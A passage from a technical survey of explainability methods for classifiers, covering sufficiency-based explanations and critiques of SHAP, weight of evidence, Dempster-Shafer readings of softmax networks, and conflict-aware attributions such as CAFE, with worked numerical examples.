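- petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin)
- age over five and no vomiting
- age over five and neck stiffness
- age over five, an urban home, seizures and headache

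The answer can change only if at least one feature changes in each of the four sets. Petechiae must therefore change, and changing the age group would change a feature in each of the other three sets. If the age group stays the same, petechiae, vomiting and neck stiffness must all change, along with at least one of home, seizures and headache.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The same features are relevant if the definition uses contrastive explanations instead. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation. For this patient, seven of the nine features are relevant, coma and sex are irrelevant, and no feature is necessary. Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that the relevant features are exactly those that appear in some minimal adversarial example, meaning an altered input that gets a different answer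 and has no unnecessary changes.

### The two-feature counterexample

Critics of SHAP use these definitions to argue that it can rank features in the wrong order. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest case, a model with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$.

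At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees that output, but fixing $x_2$ does not, because the output could then be 3/2. So feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

SHAP gives each set of features a value equal to the model's average output when those features are fixed and the others vary. If all inputs are equally likely, the averages are as follows.

| Fixed features | Possible outputs | Average |
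|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If feature 1 joins first, it raises the average by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1. If it joins second, it lowers the average by 1/4, from 5/4 to 1. Its SHAP score is the mean of these two changes, which is 0, even though feature 1 guarantees the answer. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 1/4. This is the whole change from 3/4 to 1, even though feature 2 is irrelevant to the answer.

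Other models can have this kind of problem too. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that it can occur in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, whatever the number of features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model with real-valued inputs and an output that can change only at a limited rate. Its one relevant feature also gets a score of 0.

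Huang and Marques-Silva also measured how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the meningitis tree and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five classifiers built from public datasets, it happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. None of these models was a neural network, because exact SHAP scores are feasible to compute only for simple models.

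### How far the objection reaches

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it measures how the average output changes as features are fixed, and was never a test of sufficiency. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and say they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead decision-makers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also cites a claim by early advocates of the method that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of 0.

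The reply refutes the claim that SHAP breaks its own rules. The axiom gives 0 to a feature that makes no difference to any set, and feature 2 makes a difference when $x_1$ is free to vary. The two scores also add up to 1/4, the difference between the output, 1, and the average, 3/4. They correctly explain how the output came to be above average.

SHAP can also record that a feature opposes an answer, which relevancy cannot, because a feature either helps to guarantee the answer or does nothing. A second patient in the meningitis data had the same answer as the first but no petechiae. This answer had two abductive explanations, age over five with a rural home and age over five with no vomiting. Petechiae were irrelevant because they appeared in neither, yet their absence had a SHAP score of −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 that home and vomiting each received. Huang and Marques-Silva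 count this as an error. But the presence of petechiae alone would have guaranteed the answer, so their absence lowered the average output. If support is a share of the score, −0.143 is opposition.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of how people use the scores. Someone who wanted to change the output of the two-feature model would see scores of 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$, and so would change $x_2$, which would have no effect. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because two opposite movements cancel, as in the "exclusive or" network. It also depends on how common each input is. If $x_2$ were 1 in only a quarter of cases, $x_1$ would score 0.125 and $x_2$ would score 0.375, although the guarantee would be unchanged.

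A single exceptional input can break a guarantee, even if that input almost never occurs. For numerical outputs, the guarantee also depends on how large a change counts as a different answer. The 2026 version of the two-feature example requires the output to be exactly equal. The 2024 version allows a difference of up to 0.5, so fixing $x_2$ would also be sufficient, since 3/2 differs from 1 by 0.5. Both features would then be relevant, and the contrast would largely disappear.

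Given this objection, we cannot use a SHAP score to determine whether a feature guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the score may still be meaningful.

### A repaired score

Létoffé and colleagues do not blame Shapley values themselves. They trace the problem to the value SHAP assigns to each set of features, and they replace the average output with

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

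The rest of the calculation stays the same. A feature gets credit for each order in which adding it makes the set sufficient. In the two-feature model, adding feature 1 always does this and adding feature 2 never does, so their scores are 1 and 0. For the patient without petechiae, age gets 2/3, home and vomiting get 1/6 each, and the other six features get 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's repaired score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

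The repaired scores are never negative, so they no longer show which features oppose a decision. They also add up to 1 for every classification, whether the network's logit was barely ahead or far ahead, so their total cannot be used to compare how strongly different decisions are supported.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change. They kept the ordinary SHAP software but replaced the model's output with 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes. They tested this on six small decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva had used as counterexamples. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. The modified version could still make this mistake on other models, since SHAP can fail even when the output is only 0 or 1.

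Computing the full repair is NP-hard even for some simple families of models whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore estimates the scores with a program called nuSHAP. The program draws random orders of the features and finds, in each order, the feature that completes a sufficient set. To test whether a set is sufficient, it searches a sample of inputs for one that matches the original input on those features but has a different answer. If it finds none, it treats the set as sufficient.

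A comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP covered ten tables of data and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both programs used the same samples. Rank-biased overlap measured how closely rankings of the top five features agreed. It is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they share no features.

| Dataset | Number of features | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
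| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. This follows only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. The experiment measures disagreement between two definitions, and no independent test showed which ranking was more useful. Marques-Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that nuSHAP's explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. For example, on MNIST, a set of pixels that passed the test on about 2,900 sampled images could still fail on an image outside the sample.

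Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) criticize even exact scores of this kind. Their paper, *Shapley Revisited*, studies the same 0-or-1 scheme in databases, where it divides responsibility for a query's answer among the stored facts. They find that the scores are hard to compute. The scores are also hard to interpret, because seemingly unrelated facts can change how the scores of two facts compare. They also argue that only two of the four Shapley axioms are clearly desirable in databases, so the axioms do not make the scheme necessary.

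Their alternative uses only the minimal sets that guarantee the answer and scores each fact by a weighted count of the sets that contain it. They suggest that a similar definition could fix some of SHAP's problems, though it would take more computation. If each set's weight were one divided by its size, then for the patient without petechiae, age would score 1, and home and vomiting would score 1/2 each. These scores are easy to trace back to the two abductive explanations.

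### The cost of proving a guarantee

To prove a guarantee for a neural network, researchers translate the network into a logical formula. They add constraints that fix the chosen features and require a different answer, then have a solver search for an input that satisfies the whole formula. If no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient to guarantee the answer.

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. If the solver then finds an input with a different answer, the feature is fixed again. In the three-input network, freeing $x_1$ first leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ fixed, whereas freeing $x_2$ first leaves $x_1$ and $x_3$. Both results are correct, so the explanation a user sees depends on the order. Kolárik and colleagues note that SHAP scores can help to choose a good order, because freeing the less important features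 first tends to give smaller explanations.

This takes one search per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image. Testing features in groups can reduce the number of searches when the final explanation is small. Each search is hard because each ReLU can be on or off, so every extra unit can double the number of combinations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes these verification problems as NP-complete. Its method first looks for a guarantee in a smaller, simplified network, built so that any set of features that is sufficient there is also sufficient in the original. The resulting set may contain features that the original network doesn't need, so the method gradually restores detail.

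Distance-restricted explanations give a weaker guarantee, which covers only inputs within a set distance of the actual one. Its strength depends on that distance. For images, a restricted guarantee may be closer to what users want, since an unrestricted one must hold even if every pixel outside the explanation turns into noise.

Other methods describe a larger region in which the answer holds. In the three-input network, the condition $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$ guarantees class 1 without fixing any input. Kolárik and colleagues built SpEXplAIn to find such conditions. They demonstrate it on a heart-attack risk network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, and on an MNIST network with 200 hidden units. More hidden layers slow it down considerably.

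*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) scales much further with a method called FaVeX, which handles image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of units. Developers had trained these networks to be provably robust to small changes, which makes them easier to verify. Even so, FaVeX takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters. It is for ReLU networks without feedback loops, and extending such proofs to other architectures at scale would require better verification methods. Such proofs remain far from feasible for large language models.

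### Neurons sufficient for a language model's next word

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply sufficiency to language models, but test it by sampling instead of proving it. They look for a small set of neurons that keeps the model's next word the same when the prompt changes. They fix these neurons at chosen activations, sample altered versions of the prompt, and call the set sufficient if the model still produces the original word at least 90% of the time.

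The search starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output. WASD tests neurons in order of contribution, keeps those that raise the success rate, and stops when the rate reaches 90%. It then removes any neuron that isn't needed to maintain that rate. This does not always find the smallest possible set.

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with 1,820 film-review sentences and 2,191 factual prompts. For comparison, they fixed the three, five or ten neurons with the highest contributions in the graph.

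| Neurons fixed | Same word, film reviews | Same word, factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 highest contributions | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| 5 highest contributions | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| 10 highest contributions | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| WASD's set | 91.9% | 92.6% |

WASD's sets contained an average of only 1.5 neurons for the film reviews and 2.8 for the factual prompts. The success rates just above 90% are unsurprising, since the search continues until it reaches that level. The small size of the sets is more informative. So is the poor performance of the neurons that contributed most to the output score, which shows that a large contribution was a bad guide to which neurons could keep the answer the same.

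However, WASD fixes neurons at 6.5 times their highest activation across altered versions of the prompt, rather than at their activations on the original prompt. The comparison sets were also amplified, by factors tuned for each set size. The experiment therefore shows that one to three neurons can force a word when their activations are far above normal. An abductive explanation keeps features at their actual values, and the experiment did not test whether these neurons would force the word at their ordinary activations.

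## Support as evidence for and against an answer

Most evidence is weaker than a guarantee. A fever, for example, makes flu more likely but doesn't prove it. Researchers who treat features as evidence measure this partial support. Many of them also total the evidence for and against an answer separately, because a decision with strong evidence on both sides differs from one with hardly any evidence, even if the answer has the same probability in both cases.

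### Good's weight of evidence

Alan Turing scored evidence numerically while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in 1941. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked there too, later developed the idea at book length: Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, gave the intuitive notion of weighing evidence a numerical meaning based on log-odds. The weight of evidence $E$ in favour of a hypothesis $H$ is

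$$W(H\!:\!E) = \log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)} .$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing $E$ if $H$ is true, and the bottom is its probability if $H$ is false. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{initial log-odds} + \text{weight of evidence}.$$

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so it adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of "loaded". A roll other than six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so it adds log 0.8, or −0.22. One six and three other rolls add about 0.02 in total, which leaves the log-odds almost unchanged.

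A simpler measure would be the rise in the probability of $H$. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* rejects it because a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 would count the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1, although the second ends in certainty. Good instead requires that the weight depend only on the two probabilities in the fraction, that the final probability depend only on the weight and the initial probability, and that the weights of successive pieces of evidence add up. Apart from the choice of base, only the logarithm above meets all three conditions. Turing used base 10 and called the unit a ban. Good thought a tenth of a ban, or 0.23 on the scale of the dog-and-cat example, was about the smallest weight a person can perceive.

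The rule for adding two pieces of evidence is

$$W(H\!:\!E \text{ and } F) = W(H\!:\!E) + W(H\!:\!F \mid E) .$$

The last term is the weight of $F$ for someone who already knows $E$. It equals the weight of $F$ alone if $E$ and $F$ are independent both when $H$ is true and when $H$ is false. Otherwise the difference can be large. Suppose 60% of dogs and 20% of cats in a collection have floppy ears, and a detector fires exactly when an animal has them. Its firing has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "dog". A second detector that always agrees with the first adds nothing, so the total is still 1.1, all of it credited to whichever detector is counted first. Treating the two as independent would wrongly give a total of 2.2.

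Good compares positive and negative weights to weights in the two pans of a scale, but his formula gives only the difference between them. In the discussion printed with Good's survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld contrasted this with an older idea from John Maynard Keynes, who treated weight as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability as reflecting the difference. Keynes's weight can only grow as evidence comes in. Good's total is back near zero after the four throws of the die, even though someone who has seen them knows more than someone who has seen none.

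### The probabilities a network does not supply

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned Good's formula into a method for explaining classifiers. They were drawn to its contrast between hypotheses, since people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. The alternative to flu need not be "not flu". It can be a cold, or a whole group of diseases:

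$$W(h/h'\!:\!E) = \log\frac{P(E\mid h)}{P(E\mid h')} .$$

When there are many classes, the method explains a prediction in steps. It might first weigh the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. At each step it shows the initial log-odds separately, so a disease doesn't appear to have strong evidence just because it is common. It can also group features, for example by treating an image patch as one piece of evidence.

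*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the example of a classifier that labelled a breast tumour malignant. The initial log-odds and the cells' radius and area counted slightly against that answer, while the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly for it.

That classifier was a naive Bayes model, which calculates the necessary probabilities as part of its ordinary work. For feature $i$, the method needs

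$$P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, \text{class}) ,$$

the probability of the feature's value among inputs of that class that share the values of the earlier features. A neural network classifier computes the reverse, the probability of the class given the whole input. It has no model of how common a patch of fur is among pictures of dogs.

Someone who knows how common each class is can subtract the initial log-odds from a linear layer's score to get the total weight of evidence. But even a single linear layer does not determine how to divide this total among the features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that a feature's weight of evidence equals its attribution score, activation times weight, if the features are independent within each class. So the fur score of 1.6 in the dog-and-cat example is a weight of evidence in Good's sense only if fur, ears, collar and whiskers are independent among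 dogs and also among cats.

For a network, the researchers therefore train a second model to estimate the missing probabilities. They train it on the network's predictions rather than the true labels, because the aim is to explain the network. In the 2019 paper, such a model scored seven-by-seven-pixel patches for a network that reads handwritten digits. In one explanation, the patches that favoured 4 or 9 over 3 or 7 were parts of the image that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

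The explanation is then only as good as the second model. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the estimates, the errors shrank as the number of samples grew. But the classifier in this test treated its features as independent, as did the model that estimated its probabilities, so the test could not show how much error the independence assumption would cause for a neural network.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) builds on Good's observation that a weight of evidence should be as informative as the evidence it came from. For example, a model should assign a weight of 2 about 7.4 (e²) times as often when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. If a model's ratio fails this check, it is not properly a weight of evidence.

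### Belief, doubt and "don't know"

Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of work by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, keeps evidence for an answer separate from evidence against it, while Good's formula combines them into one net value. The theory divides one unit of belief, called the mass, among sets of answers. With two classes, some mass can go to "dog", some to "cat", and some to the set containing both. Mass on the set containing both means "don't know", because it doesn't favor either answer.

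The simplest piece of evidence gives a degree of support $s$ to one answer and leaves $1-s$ on "don't know". Its weight is

$$w = -\ln(1-s) .$$

No support means a weight of 0, and the weight grows without limit as support approaches 1. The logarithm makes weights add. If two independent pieces of evidence favour the same answer, the uncommitted mass after both is $(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$, so the combined weight is $w_1+w_2$. In the first dog picture, fur with a weight of 1.6 gives "dog" support of 0.80, and ears with a weight of 0.9 give 0.59. Together they leave 0.20 × 0.41 = 0.08 uncommitted, which corresponds to a weight of 2.5. (Despite the shared name, this is a different quantity from Good's weight of evidence.)

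Dempster's rule handles evidence that disagrees. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common:

$$m(Z) = \frac{\sum_{X\cap Y=Z} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y)}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \sum_{X\cap Y=\varnothing} m_1(X)\,m_2(Y) .$$

"Dog" and "don't know" have "dog" in common. "Dog" and "cat" have nothing in common, so their product goes into the conflict $\kappa$. The rule discards $\kappa$ and scales up the remaining masses so that they add to 1. Good was not persuaded and wrote that he did not yet understand Shafer's theory.

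### A softmax classifier as a combination of evidence

In 2018 Thierry Denœux proved that nobody has to build a special network to get these masses. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, starts with the features in the last hidden layer and gives feature $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \beta_j a_j + \alpha_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is its activation, $\beta_j$ its weight for "dog" minus its weight for "cat", and $\alpha_j$ an offset. The offsets must add up to the layer's bias. A positive $w_j$ is evidence for "dog" and a negative one is evidence for "cat".

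Adding the positive weights gives total support $w^+$, and adding the sizes of the negative ones gives total opposition $w^-$. Dempster's rule then combines one body of evidence for "dog", with degree of support $1-e^{-w^+}$, and one for "cat", with degree of support $1-e^{-w^-}$:

$$m(\text{dog}) = \frac{(1-e^{-w^+})\,e^{-w^-}}{1-\kappa}, \qquad m(\text{cat}) = \frac{(1-e^{-w^-})\,e^{-w^+}}{1-\kappa},$$

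$$m(\text{don't know}) = \frac{e^{-w^+-w^-}}{1-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = (1-e^{-w^+})(1-e^{-w^-}) .$$

The plausibility of "dog" is all the mass that does not contradict it, namely the mass on "dog" plus the mass on "don't know". This sum simplifies to $e^{-w^-}/(1-\kappa)$, so an answer is plausible when there is little evidence against it. In the same way, the plausibility of "cat" is $e^{-w^+}/(1-\kappa)$. Dividing the plausibility of "dog" by the sum of the two gives

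$$\frac{e^{-w^-}}{e^{-w^-}+e^{-w^+}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^+-w^-)}} ,$$

which is exactly the probability that the network outputs. With more than two classes, each feature gives evidence either for a class or for all the others together, and Denœux shows that the plausibilities again reproduce the softmax.

The bias in the dog-and-cat layer is zero, so the simplest choice is to set every offset to zero. The weights of evidence then equal the attribution scores.

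| Picture | Support | Opposition | Mass on "dog" | Mass on "cat" | "Don't know" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With whiskers | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.858 |
| Fur and ears only | 1.8 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.858 |

The two pictures have the same probability but different masses. The first has some evidence for "cat" and little uncommitted belief, while the second has no evidence for "cat" and a sixth of its belief uncommitted. In an extreme case, a probability of one half can mean either that all the mass is on "don't know" or that it is split equally between two strongly supported answers.

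The first picture gets slightly more belief in "dog" than the second, even though whiskers count against that answer. Before rescaling, conflict takes up 0.66 of the first picture's mass and "dog" has only 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which raises "dog" to 0.85.

Denœux applied the masses to data from 462 South African men, predicting heart attacks from age and LDL cholesterol. An age above about 50 and an LDL level above about 6.9 were each evidence for a heart attack. A man close to both cut-offs and a young man with high cholesterol both had a probability of a heart attack near one half, but the first man's mass was mostly uncommitted, while the second man had conflicting evidence.

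Denœux then let the classifier answer only when belief in one class exceeded the plausibility of the other. This rule left 42.2% of cases undecided and reduced wrong answers from 31.4% to 12.0% of all cases. Forced answers on the undecided cases would have been wrong about 46% of the time, which is close to chance. But Denœux didn't compare the rule with the obvious alternative of withholding an answer whenever the probability is near one half, so the experiment doesn't show that separating support from opposition was responsible for the drop in errors.

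### Offsets that training does not fix

Training determines the sum of the offsets, which is the bias, but not the individual offsets. Adding 1 to one offset and subtracting 1 from another changes the support and opposition but leaves every prediction the same. With more than two classes, adding the same number to a feature's weight for every class also leaves every probability the same.

Denœux fills the gap with the least commitment principle: among all the readings that fit, choose the one that claims the least evidence. In practice this means minimising the sum of the squared weights of evidence over the training data. For two classes and $J$ features, where $\mu_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ and $\beta_0$ is the bias, the solution is

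$$w_j = \beta_j(a_j-\mu_j) + \frac{1}{J}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_q \beta_q\mu_q\Big) .$$

Each feature counts by how far it departs from its average, and the features share the score of an average input equally.

This can greatly change the dog-and-cat example. Suppose the average activations are 1.5 for fur, 1.0 for ears, 0.2 for the collar and 1.0 for whiskers. The average picture then has a score of 1.2, which is split equally among the four features, giving 0.3 each.

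| Feature | With whiskers, zero offsets | With whiskers, Denœux's offsets | Fur and ears only, zero offsets | Fur and ears only, Denœux's offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Ears | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Collar | +0.5 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Whiskers | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +1.1 |
| Net score | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

Opposition in the first picture drops from 1.2 to 0.1, and its masses become 0.84 for "dog", 0.02 for "cat" and 0.15 for "don't know". These are almost the same as the second picture's masses, which stay at 0.83, 0 and 0.17. In the second picture, the strongest evidence for "dog" is now the absence of whiskers.

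The network makes the same predictions under both readings, so its behaviour cannot show which is correct. Denœux's principle is a reasonable convention for choosing one, but the amount of conflict it reveals depends partly on that convention.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any softmax network fits a scheme in which the exponential of each logit is a score for that class. Treating these scores as amounts of evidence has the same weakness, because adding 10 to every logit multiplies the evidence by about 22,000 without changing any of the probabilities.

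### Features as independent witnesses

Dempster's rule also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Hidden units in a network compute their activations from the same input and learn together, so their evidence is not independent. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) applies the rule to the nodes of decision trees and acknowledges that they are not independent either. It treats this as harmless in a small tree, where the few nodes along a path carry complementary evidence. In a deep tree, each correlated node reduces the "don't know" mass again, even without new information.

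The damage is less obvious in a trained softmax layer, where training sets all the weights together. Two identical fur detectors can share one detector's weight between them, which keeps the total correct. But they can also get large weights of opposite sign, such as +5 and −4. If both have an activation of 1, Dempster's rule gives a conflict of 0.975 and leaves less than 0.01 on "don't know". Merging them into a single detector with a weight of +1 removes the conflict and leaves 0.37 on "don't know", although the picture and the prediction are the same. Denœux points out that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also keeps the weights of evidence small, which should make such pairs less common.

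Conflict may still be useful as a warning sign. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied Denœux's construction to the last layer of three models that answer questions about images. It used the highest conflict at any word of an answer as a sign that the answer might not match the image. On average, this score separated wrong answers from right ones better than five simpler measures of uncertainty. This is evidence that the score is useful in practice, but not that it measures disagreement between independent sources.

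### Conflicts inside the network

Denœux's masses describe the last layer, but features can cancel before they reach it. Consider a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as

$$\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2) ,$$

where $x_1$ records chest pain and $x_2$ records that the pain gets worse with breathing. When both are 1, the expression inside is −0.1 and the output is 0. Small changes to either symptom leave it at 0, so gradient times input scores both symptoms 0, as if the network had ignored them. Yet without $x_2$ the output would have been 0.9.

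This example comes from Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. They say that one feature counteracts another if restoring it reverses some of the other's effect, and they measure the conflict by the size of the reversal, which is 0.9 here. Their method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), gives each feature one score for its positive influence and another for its negative influence. It scores the biases separately.

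CAFE carries a positive and a negative total forward through the network. At a linear layer, the product of a total and a weight goes to the positive total if their signs match and to the negative total if they differ. At a nonlinear unit, CAFE calculates the effects of the positive inputs alone, the negative inputs alone, and both together. The user chooses a constant $c$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the cancelled influence to include. For the heart-attack unit, $c=0$ gives both symptoms a score of 0, and $c=1$ gives chest pain +0.9 and breathing −0.9. A backward pass then divides the totals among the input features. Dejl and colleagues prove that the scores satisfy completeness for every value of $c$, once the bias scores are included.

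The method also addresses features that score 0 because their effects cancel. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, considers a network whose output is 1 when its two inputs are equal. At the input (1, 1), integrated gradients and the other methods compared gave both inputs a score of 0. CAFE with $c=1$ gave each input a positive score of +1 and a negative score of −1, and gave the bias +1. The output of 1 therefore came from the bias, while each input had positive and negative effects that cancelled.

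Another example from that paper shows a problem with including cancelled influence. The network uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and its output rises by 0.11 from the baseline.

| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| CAFE, $c=0$ | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| CAFE, $c=1$ | +49.16 and −0.05 | +0.16 and −49.16 |

Changing the second input, which can only push the unit down, could have raised the output by at most 0.16, so integrated gradients greatly exaggerate its effect. CAFE does not do this with $c=0$, but with $c=1$ almost all the support and opposition it reports is influence that never reached the output. The size of the conflict depends on the choice of $c$, which, like Denœux's offsets, the network's predictions do not determine.

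Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on seven sets of tabular data, including credit and hospital records. They altered the inputs and measured the error in predicting the change in output from each method's scores. For ordinary feedforward networks, CAFE with $c=0.5$ matched or beat every method of similar speed. On one credit dataset, its error for small alterations was 11.89, compared with 13.81 for integrated gradients and 12.39 for a much slower estimate of Shapley values. The slower method had a lower error on another dataset, and many of the differences were tiny. For transformers built for tables, CAFE beat the fast methods on five of the seven datasets.

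These tests used each feature's positive score minus its negative score, so they support CAFE as an ordinary attribution method but leave its main novelty, the separate positive and negative scores, largely untested on real data. On artificial data with known conflicts, $c=1$ did best.

Dejl and colleagues also estimated how common conflicts are by counting inactive units with non-zero inputs. On average, these made up 49% of the units in the feedforward networks and 30% in the transformers.

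The separate totals helped to distinguish unfamiliar inputs that lack evidence from those whose evidence conflicts. Dejl and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, in which both digits indicated the class. They then replaced the lower digit with either a picture of clothing or a random digit. The network's highest logit fell by a similar amount in both cases, but the conflict score, which is the smaller of total support and total opposition, tended to rise with the random digits, where the two halves pointed to different classes. Dejl and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory. Opoku and Banahene use a score related to the conflict score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

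### Belief-function layers

Since the masses that Denœux reads into a finished network depend on a convention, another approach is to train a network that outputs masses directly. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, does this with three output heads, small layers that all read the same internal features. Head $s$ calculates a non-negative amount of evidence $e_{i,s}$ for each class $i$ and turns it into

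$$m_s(i) = \frac{e_{i,s}}{E_s+W}, \qquad m_s(\text{don't know}) = \frac{W}{E_s+W} ,$$

where $E_s$ is the head's total evidence and $W$ is a constant equal to the number of classes. A head with no evidence puts all its mass on "don't know".

Sulc combines the heads with a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1987. It multiplies masses as Dempster's rule does, but adds the conflict to "don't know" instead of discarding it:

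$$m(\text{don't know}) = m_1(\text{don't know})\,m_2(\text{don't know}) + \kappa .$$

The first term is mass that neither source committed to an answer, and the second is mass that they committed to different answers. Yager's rule, applied with zero offsets to the total support and opposition in the first dog picture, gives 0.29 to "dog", 0.03 to "cat" and 0.68 to "don't know". The picture with only fur and ears has no conflict, so it keeps 0.83 and 0.17. Strong opposition now sharply lowers belief in "dog", as one might expect. But the plausibilities no longer reproduce the network's probability, so Yager's rule cannot replace Dempster's in Denœux's theorem.

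Sulc also argues that Yager's rule is easier to train with. Dempster's rule divides by $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the conflict between the sources, so the divisor approaches zero as they near complete disagreement. For two sources backing different classes, the steepest slope of Dempster's rule rises from 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 to about 5,000 at 0.9998, and training then needs an artificial limit on the division. The slope of Yager's rule never exceeds 1.

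The main experiment compared the "don't know" mass with disagreement among people. The network learned from one label per image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, without data on how people had disagreed about them. About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images. The rank correlation between their disagreement and the "don't know" mass was 0.278 with Yager's rule and 0.263 with Dempster's, so both rules ordered the images about equally well. The size of the mass differed more, averaging 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's on the most disputed tenth of the images.

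Sulc concludes that only Yager's version can be read as an amount of ignorance. But 0.044 is small for images that people found hard to label, and the training objective directly penalises "don't know" mass, which affects its overall level. In a second test, on 1,514 sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.346. The entropy of an ordinary softmax, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, did better at 0.390.

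Dempster's rule was also better than Yager's at recognising images from outside the training collection. Its average score was 0.912, against 0.860 for Yager's rule, where 1 means perfect separation. A group of five ordinary networks scored 0.954. With either rule, the network classified about 94% of the familiar images correctly.

The heads share the same internal features, so they are not independent sources. Sulc added a learned discount that should reduce the influence of an unreliable head, but when one head received badly corrupted features, the network still gave it a reliability of 0.99995.

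Yager's rule has a further drawback when applied to individual features, because the result depends on the order in which they are combined. Sulc found that changing the order of the heads altered no classification on the CIFAR-10 test images, but the average conflict there was only 0.022. Features can conflict far more. In the first dog picture, combining fur, ears, collar and whiskers gives "dog" 0.29 if whiskers come last and 0.74 if they come first.

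## Support as a match with the class's usual features and with past examples

A network can call a picture a dog with high confidence even if the picture doesn't look like any dog in its training data. Attribution scores would not reveal this, because they describe only the network's response to that one picture. Some researchers therefore compare the picture with the training data, and consider the decision well supported when the active features are the ones that usually accompanied the same answer in training, or when the most similar training examples have the same label.

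### The usual features of a class

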